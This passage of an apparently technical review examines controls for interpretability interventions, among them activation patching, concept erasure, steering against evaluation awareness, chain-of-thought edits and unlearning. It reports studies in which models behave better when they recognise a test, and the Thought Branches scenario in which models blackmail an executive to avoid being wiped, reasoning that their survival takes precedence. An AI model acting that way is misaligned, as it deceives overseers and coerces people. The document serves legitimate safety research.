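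A theorem in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) suggests that both descriptions, a dormant route and a cancelled signal, can be correct. If you split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the MLP block, patching the trained direction removed 46.7% of the lead, while patching the whole block increased the lead by 8%. By this approximation, patching the rest of the block would increase it by about 55%. Under either description, the network doesn't get the 46.7% from this block in normal operation.

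The size of the effect follows from simple geometry. Let Δ be the difference between the two natural states and w the direction in which the output is most sensitive. To a first approximation:

- effect of patching the whole state = w·Δ
- effect of patching along d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If Δ is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1), patching the whole state has no effect, because the states differ only along a direction that doesn't affect the output. Patching only along the diagonal between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5.

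DAS tends to find such diagonals because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect even after the edit has matched the real effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models, mainly at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with the usual objective exceeded that effect on almost all tasks, and its effect was three times as large for film reviews in one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the real effect, most of the excess disappeared. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Whole-state patching needs no training, so it is an easy reference to report next to any trained direction.

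### Deleting a single concept

Instead of swapping a feature for another value, a researcher can delete it and see whether the model still performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, when it predicts words. Their method has three steps:

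1. Train a linear classifier to predict the part of speech from BERT's activations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses and train a new classifier on what is left. Repeat until the classifier does no better than always guessing the most common category.
3. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

They added two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions to estimate how much harm deleting any directions would do. In the second, they gave the correct part of speech back as an extra input and fine-tuned the output layer, to check whether they had deleted more than the concept. If BERT had lost only the concept, its accuracy should recover.

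BERT originally predicted 94.1% of words correctly when the words were visible in the input. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9%, clearly below the 89.7% that remained after deleting random directions. Deleting information about grammatical roles, such as subject and object, lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but random deletion lowered it to 12.3%, accounting for 82 of the 87 points lost. The procedure had removed 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers, so little was left to predict from.

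The restoration control has a different weakness, which is that a full recovery can't prove the deletion removed only its target. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, its accuracy was 57.0% before any deletion, 33.3% after coarse parts of speech were deleted, and 66.5% once they were restored. Accuracy ended higher than it started because a hidden word's part of speech is a cue to the word itself, and this cue may make up for other damage, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Failure to recover is more informative. When grammatical roles were deleted and then restored, accuracy on visible words reached only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed something else as well.

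Later methods delete far fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one per category, the direction from the average activation of all other categories to the average for that category. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that removes all linear information about a concept. When the correct labels are known, this means predicting each activation from its label with ordinary linear regression and subtracting the prediction. Every category then has the same average activation, so a linear classifier can't use the activations to predict the category.

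*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment on visible words with all three methods. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, from deleting the concept and, after the slash, from deleting the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
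|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers (original) | 85.4 / 89.5 | 79.5 / 89.3 | 21.2 / 3.9 |
| Mean projection | 14.6 / 0.1 | 28.7 / 0.3 | 7.3 / 0.1 |
| LEACE | 7.3 / 0.4 | 23.2 / 0.1 | 3.9 / 0.2 |

With the original method, random deletion did more harm than deleting the concept for two of the three properties, so the test provided no evidence that BERT used those two. With mean projection and LEACE, deleting the concept always did more harm than random deletion, and restoring it brought accuracy back to over 96%. BERT does seem to use grammatical roles, but the loss from deleting them is 7 to 15 points, not 85, so most of the original loss was a side effect of the deletion method.

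The newer results still leave some doubt about the size of the effect, because LEACE causes about half as much loss as mean projection for two of the properties. The random control has also become very easy to pass, since deleting 41 random directions out of 768 barely affects BERT. A more demanding control would delete the directions for another 41-category label that is irrelevant to the task.

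LEACE's guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers, so a more flexible one may still recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that erasing a concept across the whole dataset can leave it readable among inputs that share a task label. Suppose activations along some direction are high for nouns in questions and low for nouns in statements. The two can cancel in the overall average, so LEACE does not remove the direction, but anyone looking only at questions could still use it to identify the nouns. As with the refitted probes in Jiang's study, a researcher has to check that the concept is gone before interpreting the effect on behaviour.

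### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

AI developers now use steering in safety tests because recent models often recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A developer can subtract a direction associated with tests from the model's activations and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments, both in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer simulated conversations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and sometimes increased the rate of misaligned responses. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* puts that rate at 0% without steering and 8% with it.

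Anthropic later audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested without saying so, as described in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

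A rise from 0% to 8% could have at least three causes. The model may have been behaving well only because it recognised the test. The steering may have damaged the model in general, including its ability to stick to its training. Or the direction that represents being tested may overlap with the direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so that subtracting one weakens the other. The developer can learn from the rise how the model would behave when deployed only if the first cause is the right one.

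Unrelated vectors of the same strength can test for general damage, but they can also have similar effects to the real one. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that steering towards various other properties also changed how easily models gave in to harmful requests, because those vectors overlapped with the refusal direction. A random vector can't reveal this problem because it will usually overlap very little with any given direction. A comparison edit can also fail by including some of the real target. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, tried a plane made of the refusal direction and a random direction. Control over refusals got worse in most models but remained robust in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

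Feng, Minegishi and colleagues collected passages in which QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, remarked in its written reasoning that it was being tested. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between those remarks and the surrounding text, then held 5,000 of them at their average value outside the remarks. Across several models and benchmarks, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses contained such a remark before the intervention, and at most 1.4% did afterwards. Holding the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect on the remarks, and accuracy on general benchmarks didn't change.

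QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the edit, which looks like evidence that it had been refusing because it recognised the test. But refusals fell even in responses that had never contained a remark about testing, and the remarks themselves explained only 4–10% of the decrease. The neurons' combined output turned out to include a component along the refusal direction. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues therefore repeated the edit while preserving that component. If Δ is the change the edit makes to the output and r is the refusal direction, of length 1, the new change is

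Δ − (Δ·r) r

This restored about half of the lost refusals, while the remarks about testing remained rare. So roughly half of the apparent effect of test awareness on refusal came from the edit weakening refusal directly. The other half may be a real effect of test awareness, or it may come from refusal signals that a single direction doesn't capture. These figures are for one open model and one kind of behaviour, so they can't be used to correct Anthropic's 8%, but they make it unsafe to treat that number as the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

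Freezing random neurons can lower a measure of a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish test situations from deployment and applied it to prompts before the model had written anything. Freezing 30,000 of the selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while freezing 30,000 random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop could therefore come from freezing so many neurons, regardless of which ones were chosen.

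Steering can also fail to suppress test awareness, in which case unchanged behaviour is not reassuring. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model that outputs a marker when it takes a situation to be a test. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero, and steering with vectors worked less well. Steering more strongly is not always an option. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), some combinations of strength and layer made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. An empty response contains no misbehaviour, so this damage could make a model look safer.

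The best check is to steer a model whose behaviour in deployment is already known. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints (optional notes in Python code) more often during tests than in deployment. Steering made it behave during tests as it did in deployment. They had computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not have encoded the new habit. This is good evidence that steering can reveal what a model does when it doesn't suspect a test. However, type hints are unrelated to refusing harmful requests, so the experiment could not have detected the overlap that Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found. Steering a model trained to refuse equally often in both settings would test for that overlap, because any fall in its refusals would have to be a side effect.

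### Can a model notice the edit?

An edit to the activations might also act as a cue, if the model can detect the interference. When *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* steered three open models towards the direction for tests, the models said more often that they were being tested. This shows that the injected vector influenced their reasoning, but not that they recognised it as coming from outside.

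Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested recognition more directly in 2025. He told a model that he might add a vector for some concept to its activations, then did so and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models he tested, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the most favourable layer and strength. More capable models may be better at this. In a safety test nobody warns the model about injected vectors, which probably makes detection harder. But a model that did notice one would have a new reason to suspect a test, even though the steering was meant to remove that suspicion. Random vectors would control for this only if they were as noticeable as the real one, which a researcher could check by asking the model whether it notices an injected thought under each.

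## What else changes when a step in a model's written reasoning is edited?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these chains to learn why a model did something, which helps only if the reasoning influenced the answer. A model could also choose an answer first and then write a justification for it. To test for this, researchers delete, truncate or corrupt part of the chain and check whether the answer changes. The model reads the edited chain as ordinary text, so it can treat the edit as a mistake or write the missing part again.

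Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known early tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the model's written reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, replaced the reasoning with dots, or reworded it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions, which suggests that the answer to those questions was usually fixed before the model wrote its reasoning.

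On all eight datasets, inserting a mistake into the chain of reasoning changed more answers than cutting the chain short. But after an inserted mistake, the model regenerated the rest of the chain with some randomness in its word choice, which can change an answer by itself. A sham control would have the model regenerate the rest after the original, correct sentence.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested single steps by shifting the numbers in them by 1, 2 or 3. They stopped the chain right after the step and measured the model's confidence in the answer it had originally reached. Because earlier steps might supply the same information, they did this once with those steps intact and once with their numbers altered too:

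score = ½ × (|change in confidence, earlier steps intact| + |change in confidence, earlier steps altered|)

Steps that score close to zero have been called "decorative". On a benchmark of competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps were deleted.

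A step with a low score may still have played a part. A step that defines a variable may matter only through later steps, and in this test the model has to answer before writing them. The deletion test would also miss this, because the later steps based on the definition are still in the chain. The scores also mix two interventions, since Zhao and colleagues deleted any step that contained no numbers.

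### Different edits give different verdicts

*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compared five kinds of edits on 13 models solving math problems. In small models, an arithmetic error lowered accuracy by 50–60%, skipped steps by about 10%, and superfluous steps by at most 6%. Deleting steps would therefore make them seem much less important than corrupting them would. Corrupting a step removes correct information and also adds a cue that points to a wrong answer.

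That cue can have a large effect even when the model doesn't need the reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control cars and robots. Replacing a model's reasoning with an incorrect version cut its navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. Yet models trained to decide first and explain afterwards did better than models that reasoned first. The two groups differed in training, which could explain some of the gap, but the results suggest that incorrect reasoning can mislead a model that didn't depend on its original reasoning.

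A paraphrase can lower a model's accuracy even though it keeps the meaning of the reasoning, so it may be a poor sham edit. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested paraphrasing and six other edits on nine open reasoning models, using problems that all nine had solved. Each model finished each edited chain eight times. The models usually recovered, even from a false fact or an unrelated paragraph of Wikipedia, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit.

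The rewording had removed remarks such as "wait" and "let me check". In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Most of the other edits made models express more doubt. After an inserted step, they often wrote "Wait" and checked it, even when it was correct. The paraphrase covered the whole chain up to that point, while the other edits changed only one step, so part of the damage may come from the size of the edit. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made almost no difference, but their model's chains averaged four sentences and probably contained little self-correction for paraphrasing to remove.

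A model's reasoning can also change greatly even when its answer stays the same. Inserting Wikipedia text made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average, not counting the inserted text.

### Sentences the model would have written itself

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that such edits mislead because the model would not have written the new text. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from what comes before it, and off-policy otherwise. Sentences written by hand or copied from a different context are off-policy.

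The main test used by Macar and colleagues is a fictional scenario in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. They collected 20 reasoning chains that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. For every sentence in these chains, they generated 100 new continuations to estimate how much the sentence affected the outcome.

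At the five most influential positions in each chain, they then inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's chain, or taken from the same model's chain in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same position and kept those with the intended meaning.

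Off-policy sentences had effects near zero on the rate of blackmail, and also on the rate of whistleblowing in a second scenario. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, cutting these rates by up to 100% for some targets. That figure is the best case, not the average. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. The researchers also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion:

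| Source of sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
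| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of resampled ones. Almost the same share of each shifted the model's plan (64.7% of handwritten and 67.4% of resampled sentences). Since the handwritten sentences hardly changed the final rate of blackmail, many of the shifts they caused apparently didn't last. Sentences from the same model's other chains did no better than handwritten ones, so a sentence's fit with its context seems to matter more than which model wrote it.

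The advantage of resampling may also depend on the task. On mathematical problems, 32.3% of resampled sentences had no local effect, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

### Does a model recognise text that isn't its own?

Models process their own text differently from text written by other models. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same prompts. Each model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers. This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. An edit that a large model did not write itself may therefore make the model less certain of what to write next, whatever the edit says.

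Recognising an edit when asked is a separate ability. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested it by showing four open reasoning models chains of thought, half of which had been altered. The models were only slightly better than chance at identifying the altered chains, and no better than chance when they weren't warned that edits were possible. They were much better at locating an irrelevant step, succeeding 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous one, detection fell to well below chance.

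Proprietary models may be better at this. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first established a model's stable preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and then inserted text arguing for the opposite as if the model had written it. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the text in 9–35% of cases, depending on the kind of insertion, and never disowned text it had really written. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. (Users can't edit the hidden reasoning of such models, so the researchers put this reasoning in the visible answer.)

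An answer can survive an edit because the model rejected the inserted text, even if the model would have followed its own reasoning. To control for this, Wang and colleagues also inserted text that argues for the model's usual preference. The model didn't write this text either, but the text gives it no reason to change course. All eight models tested were much more likely to resist opposing text, by returning to their usual preference, than to resist agreeing text, by departing from that preference. The content of an edit therefore matters a great deal, in addition to the fact that the model didn't write it.

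### When the model writes the idea again

After a researcher deletes a sentence, the model may write the same idea again later, much as later layers can compensate for an ablated attention head. Suppose a model blackmails Kyle in 60% of continuations when its reasoning contains a plan to do so. A researcher deletes the plan, but the model writes it again in 80% of the new continuations and blackmails Kyle in 60% of those. In the other 20%, the plan doesn't return, and the model blackmails him 10% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, so a single deletion seems to lower the rate by 10 points, although the rate is 50 points lower when the plan stays absent.

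Macar and colleagues measure this persistence as resilience, the number of times they have to resample before a removed idea stays away:

1. Generate the chain afresh from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is closer than a set threshold, generate the chain afresh from there and repeat.
4. Stop when no close match remains, or after a maximum number of rounds.

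They then compared outcomes with the original sentence present to outcomes in continuations where its idea never returned, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when there is no difference. Sentences that formed a plan stood out on this measure, whereas all kinds of sentences had seemed about equally important with a single deletion. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had a divergence of only about 0.001–0.003.

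This suggests that the statements about survival were mostly justifications and did not drive the blackmail. But a motive can influence a model without appearing in its chain of thought, and Macar and colleagues don't claim to have ruled that out. Another of their experiments shows how unmentioned information can affect a model's answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. Deleting a single sentence would reveal little about an influence spread across so many sentences.

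Resampling also leaves earlier copies of an idea in place. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that edits to single steps were uninformative because models could recover the answer from other steps, and favours intervening on groups of steps. The model can sometimes work out the answer again. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly when resampled from any step. No step then appears to affect the result, even if the model needs to write some working to reach it.

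The high importance of planning sentences may be partly built into the method. A chain that never contains anything like a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever first led the model towards one. Repeated resampling also gives the model more chances to change course. A sham could block an irrelevant idea for the same number of rounds. (Banning a particular word, such as an algorithm's name, is a cruder way to keep an idea out, because the model can express the idea in other words.)

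### What resampling leaves uncontrolled

Resampling is the text version of conditional replacement, which fills a hidden part of an input with something that fits the rest. It keeps the chain realistic, but it selects sentences that the model was already likely to write. A language model's next words depend on the text so far, so the same sentence in the same place has the same effect whether the model or a researcher put it there. The difference in effect between resampled and handwritten sentences must therefore come from their content, wording or position.

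Resampled and handwritten sentences may well differ in content. In one chain, after speculation that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." That sentence objects to a specific idea, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to almost anything. The two kinds of sentence may also appear in different contexts. Handwritten sentences can be inserted anywhere, but resampling may produce no suitable sentence where the model would almost never generate an expression of doubt. The on-policy (resampled) results could therefore come disproportionately from positions where the model was already more likely to generate one.

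In a further control, Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences with access to the probabilities the model gave to possible words. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones. Making a sentence more probable is therefore not enough to match resampling, but the two sets of sentences may also have differed in how specific their objections were.

A stricter test would use only positions where resampling produces a suitable sentence, and compare four insertions at each:

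- the resampled sentence
- a paraphrase by someone else that makes the same specific objection
- a general handwritten expression of doubt
- a resampled sentence with no deterrent meaning, as a sham

If the first two reduced blackmail equally and the third did little, the advantage of resampling would come from the specific objection. If the paraphrase also did little, the advantage would depend on the model's own wording. The sham would measure how much the outcome changes when the model continues from a harmless sentence of its own.

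An edit that has no effect also needs a positive control, to show that the method could have detected one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) includes both kinds of control in a task where models look up a chain of invented facts. It replaces the activations over one written step with those from a run where that step gives a different result, and checks whether the final answer changes to match. For the sham, it puts the same activations at a random place outside the steps. For the positive control, it alters the activations over the original fact in the prompt. If that also failed to change the answer, a lack of effect from the written step would be weak evidence that the model hadn't used it.

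## Does a wrong answer after unlearning show that the knowledge is gone?

Unlearning alters the model's weights, not its input, activations or written reasoning. Researchers usually test it by asking the model about the forget set and counting wrong answers as evidence of removal. But a model can also answer wrongly because it no longer writes coherent sentences, because a word in the question disrupts it, or because it has learned not to answer. The likelihood of each depends on what the unlearning method trained the model to do.

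### What the methods train a model to do

Most methods adjust the weights to make a sum of two terms small. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write it as

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss rises when the model gets worse on the retain set or drifts from the base model there, and λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training on a text lowers the sum

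loss = −Σ log p(word | preceding words)

over all the words in the text. Gradient ascent raises this sum for the forget set, which makes that text less likely. The sum has no upper limit. Cutting a word's probability from 1 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to it, and cutting it again from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds another 4.6, so the training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such methods notoriously unstable at scale and prone to damaging unrelated abilities. Gradient difference tries to limit the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

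total loss = −(loss on forget set) + λ × (loss on retain set)

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tested against several forms of gradient ascent, makes the push fade. If p is the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ is the probability the base model gave it, then

forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

With β set to 1, NPO's push starts out as strong as gradient ascent's. It falls to 18% of that strength once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, this weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

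The forget losses in these methods make one answer less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. A fourth method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), does train a specific response, though not a verbal one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It picks a random vector u at the start and trains one layer's activations to match a scaled copy of u whenever the model reads forget-set text. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give the loss as

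loss = a × ‖z_forget − c·u‖² + b × ‖z_retain − z_retain(base)‖²

Here z stands for the activations at the chosen layer, c sets the size of the random vector, and a and b weight the two terms. The later layers receive a meaningless signal on forget-set text and roughly their usual input on retain-set text, so the knowledge could be intact but inaccessible.

### What TOFU and WMDP score

Two benchmarks are especially common in unlearning research. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, counted 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used at least one of them.

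Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the fine-tuning is the model's only source of information about them, and a reference model is cheap to make by leaving the forget set out. The main score rests on a truth ratio for each question:

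truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded right answer

TOFU divides the average probability a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to the right one, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. If the wrong answers average 0.02 and the right one has 0.10, the ratio is 0.2, so the model evidently favours the right answer. A model that never saw the author should give both kinds of answer about the same probability, so its ratio should be nearer 1. TOFU's "forget quality" comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's ratios resemble those of the reference model. A second score, model utility, covers the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

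WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or launch a cyberattack. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. All are multiple choice with four options, and the score is accuracy. Researchers use MMLU, a general multiple-choice benchmark, to check for damage. Models learned the WMDP material in their original training, so there is usually no reference model trained without it. Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that relied on it alone.

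### Models that can no longer write

A model that writes gibberish gets every question wrong. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, measured how often gibberish explains a good forgetting score. They unlearned private facts from Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model, and counted a fact as forgotten if the model's answer lacked the key names or contradicted the original answer. GPT-4o graded the fluency of the answers from 1 to 5. In the table, fluency and perplexity refer to answers about the unlearned facts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so people usually take a low value as a sign of fluent writing.

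| Model | Facts forgotten | Other facts retained | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2% | 98% | 4.90 | 8.60 |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 6% | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 99% | 45% | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| NPO with a penalty for drifting from the base model | 82% | 35% | 4.65 | 27.08 |
| ReLearn | 88% | 74% | 4.94 | 13.23 |

Gradient difference scored perfectly on forgetting, but it had almost the lowest possible fluency and had lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep. Perplexity did not reveal the problem, because text that repeats one word is very predictable. ROUGE, a common score for how much of the original answer's wording reappears in the new one, did not reveal it either. When the model is asked for someone's email address and writes "at at", the overlap is close to zero, as it would be for a sensible answer that keeps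 the address private.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues' method, ReLearn, fine-tunes a model on vague replacement answers while preserving its ability to write coherently. The model's wrong answers are therefore easier to interpret, but they do not prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model can learn to reply vaguely to a question it could still answer.

Unlearning can damage a model well beyond the forget set. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, a form of gradient ascent with a retain term. Unlearning biology with LLMU raised the perplexity of the open model Zephyr-7B on ordinary web pages from 7.90 to about 2.1 billion, so the model could hardly predict normal text. RMU raised it only to 10.3. On Llama-3-8B, unlearning WMDP biology with LLMU cut the MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2%. So some of the loss on dangerous questions must come from whatever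 lowered the score on harmless ones.

Broken output can also be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP questions and always placed it at E. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO picked it very often, but they picked E about as often when its text was replaced with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When the options were shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had therefore been avoiding the letters A to D. This sham control is easy to run and well designed, because it changes only the meaning of the extra option.

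RMU models, by contrast, mostly stayed fluent and invented answers. They refused only 1.4% of open questions about the forget set, against 1.9% for the base model. Inventing answers is at least what one might expect from a model that never learned the subject.

### Words that act as triggers

Fluent models can also fail because they react to particular words in a question, whatever the question is about. Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. The training in unlearning is similar, though nobody intends that result. RMU pushes the activations for all the words in the forget set towards the random vector, while the retain term holds the activations for retain-set text in place. Common words occur in both sets, so the two terms oppose each other. "SARS-CoV-2" is frequent in WMDP's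 forget set, but the retain set is Wikipedia text from 2016, before the virus was named, so only the push applies to that word. The model can therefore satisfy much of the training by reacting to such words.

Dang and colleagues replaced one of the wrong options in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer was still there, and the new option was often absurd, so the questions should if anything have become easier. Accuracy instead fell by 19.0% after unlearning with RMU, and by an average of 23.3% across RMU and two variants. Across six versions of NPO and similar methods, it fell by an average of 43.3%.

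Two further results support the trigger explanation. Accuracy fell further when RMU used a larger random vector, as expected if the word was activating that vector. Adding random noise to the retain-set activations during unlearning, which trained the model to tolerate small disturbances, recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy with the RMU-type methods and half with the others. Inserting an equally out-of-place term from a field nobody unlearned, such as "photosynthesis" in an algebra question, would strengthen the case by showing how much any odd option disrupts these models.

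The result for NPO is in dispute. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in their BLUR benchmark, inserting words that are frequent in the forget set. One example is an algebra question with the options 0, 4, "Mpro" (a coronavirus enzyme) and 6. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Accuracy barely changed for gradient ascent, NPO and a method called SCRUB, and some scores rose slightly. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make forget-set words so unlikely that the model rules out the inserted option more easily. The two studies also used different words and trained their own models, and either difference could matter. The trigger effect is therefore well supported for RMU, but for NPO it may depend on such details.

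If unlearning turns virology words into triggers that disrupt a model's answers, the model would fail virology questions even with its knowledge intact, because those questions are full of such words. Dang and colleagues' experiment shows only that the words disrupt answers to other questions. They conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because a model could have both triggers and real gaps in its knowledge.

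### Questions that mix the two sets

Standard benchmarks can't expose a trigger because they test forgotten and unrelated material separately. Of the 72 papers that Thaker and colleagues counted, 82% used one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about unrelated things. A model that merely detects forbidden words and then breaks down would pass both sets. Real questions don't always fit into one set or the other. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but it is also botulinum toxin, a potential weapon, so it isn't clear whether a well-unlearned model should answer.

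Following Thaker and colleagues, Hu and colleagues combined a question about the forget set and a harmless question in a single prompt. For instance, they asked what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror and then asked about a kingdom in a different fantasy series. They measured how much of the wording of the base model's answer to the harmless question appeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. A model that had lost only the forget set should have answered the harmless question as well as before.

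| Unlearned material and method | Harmless question alone | Both questions together |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

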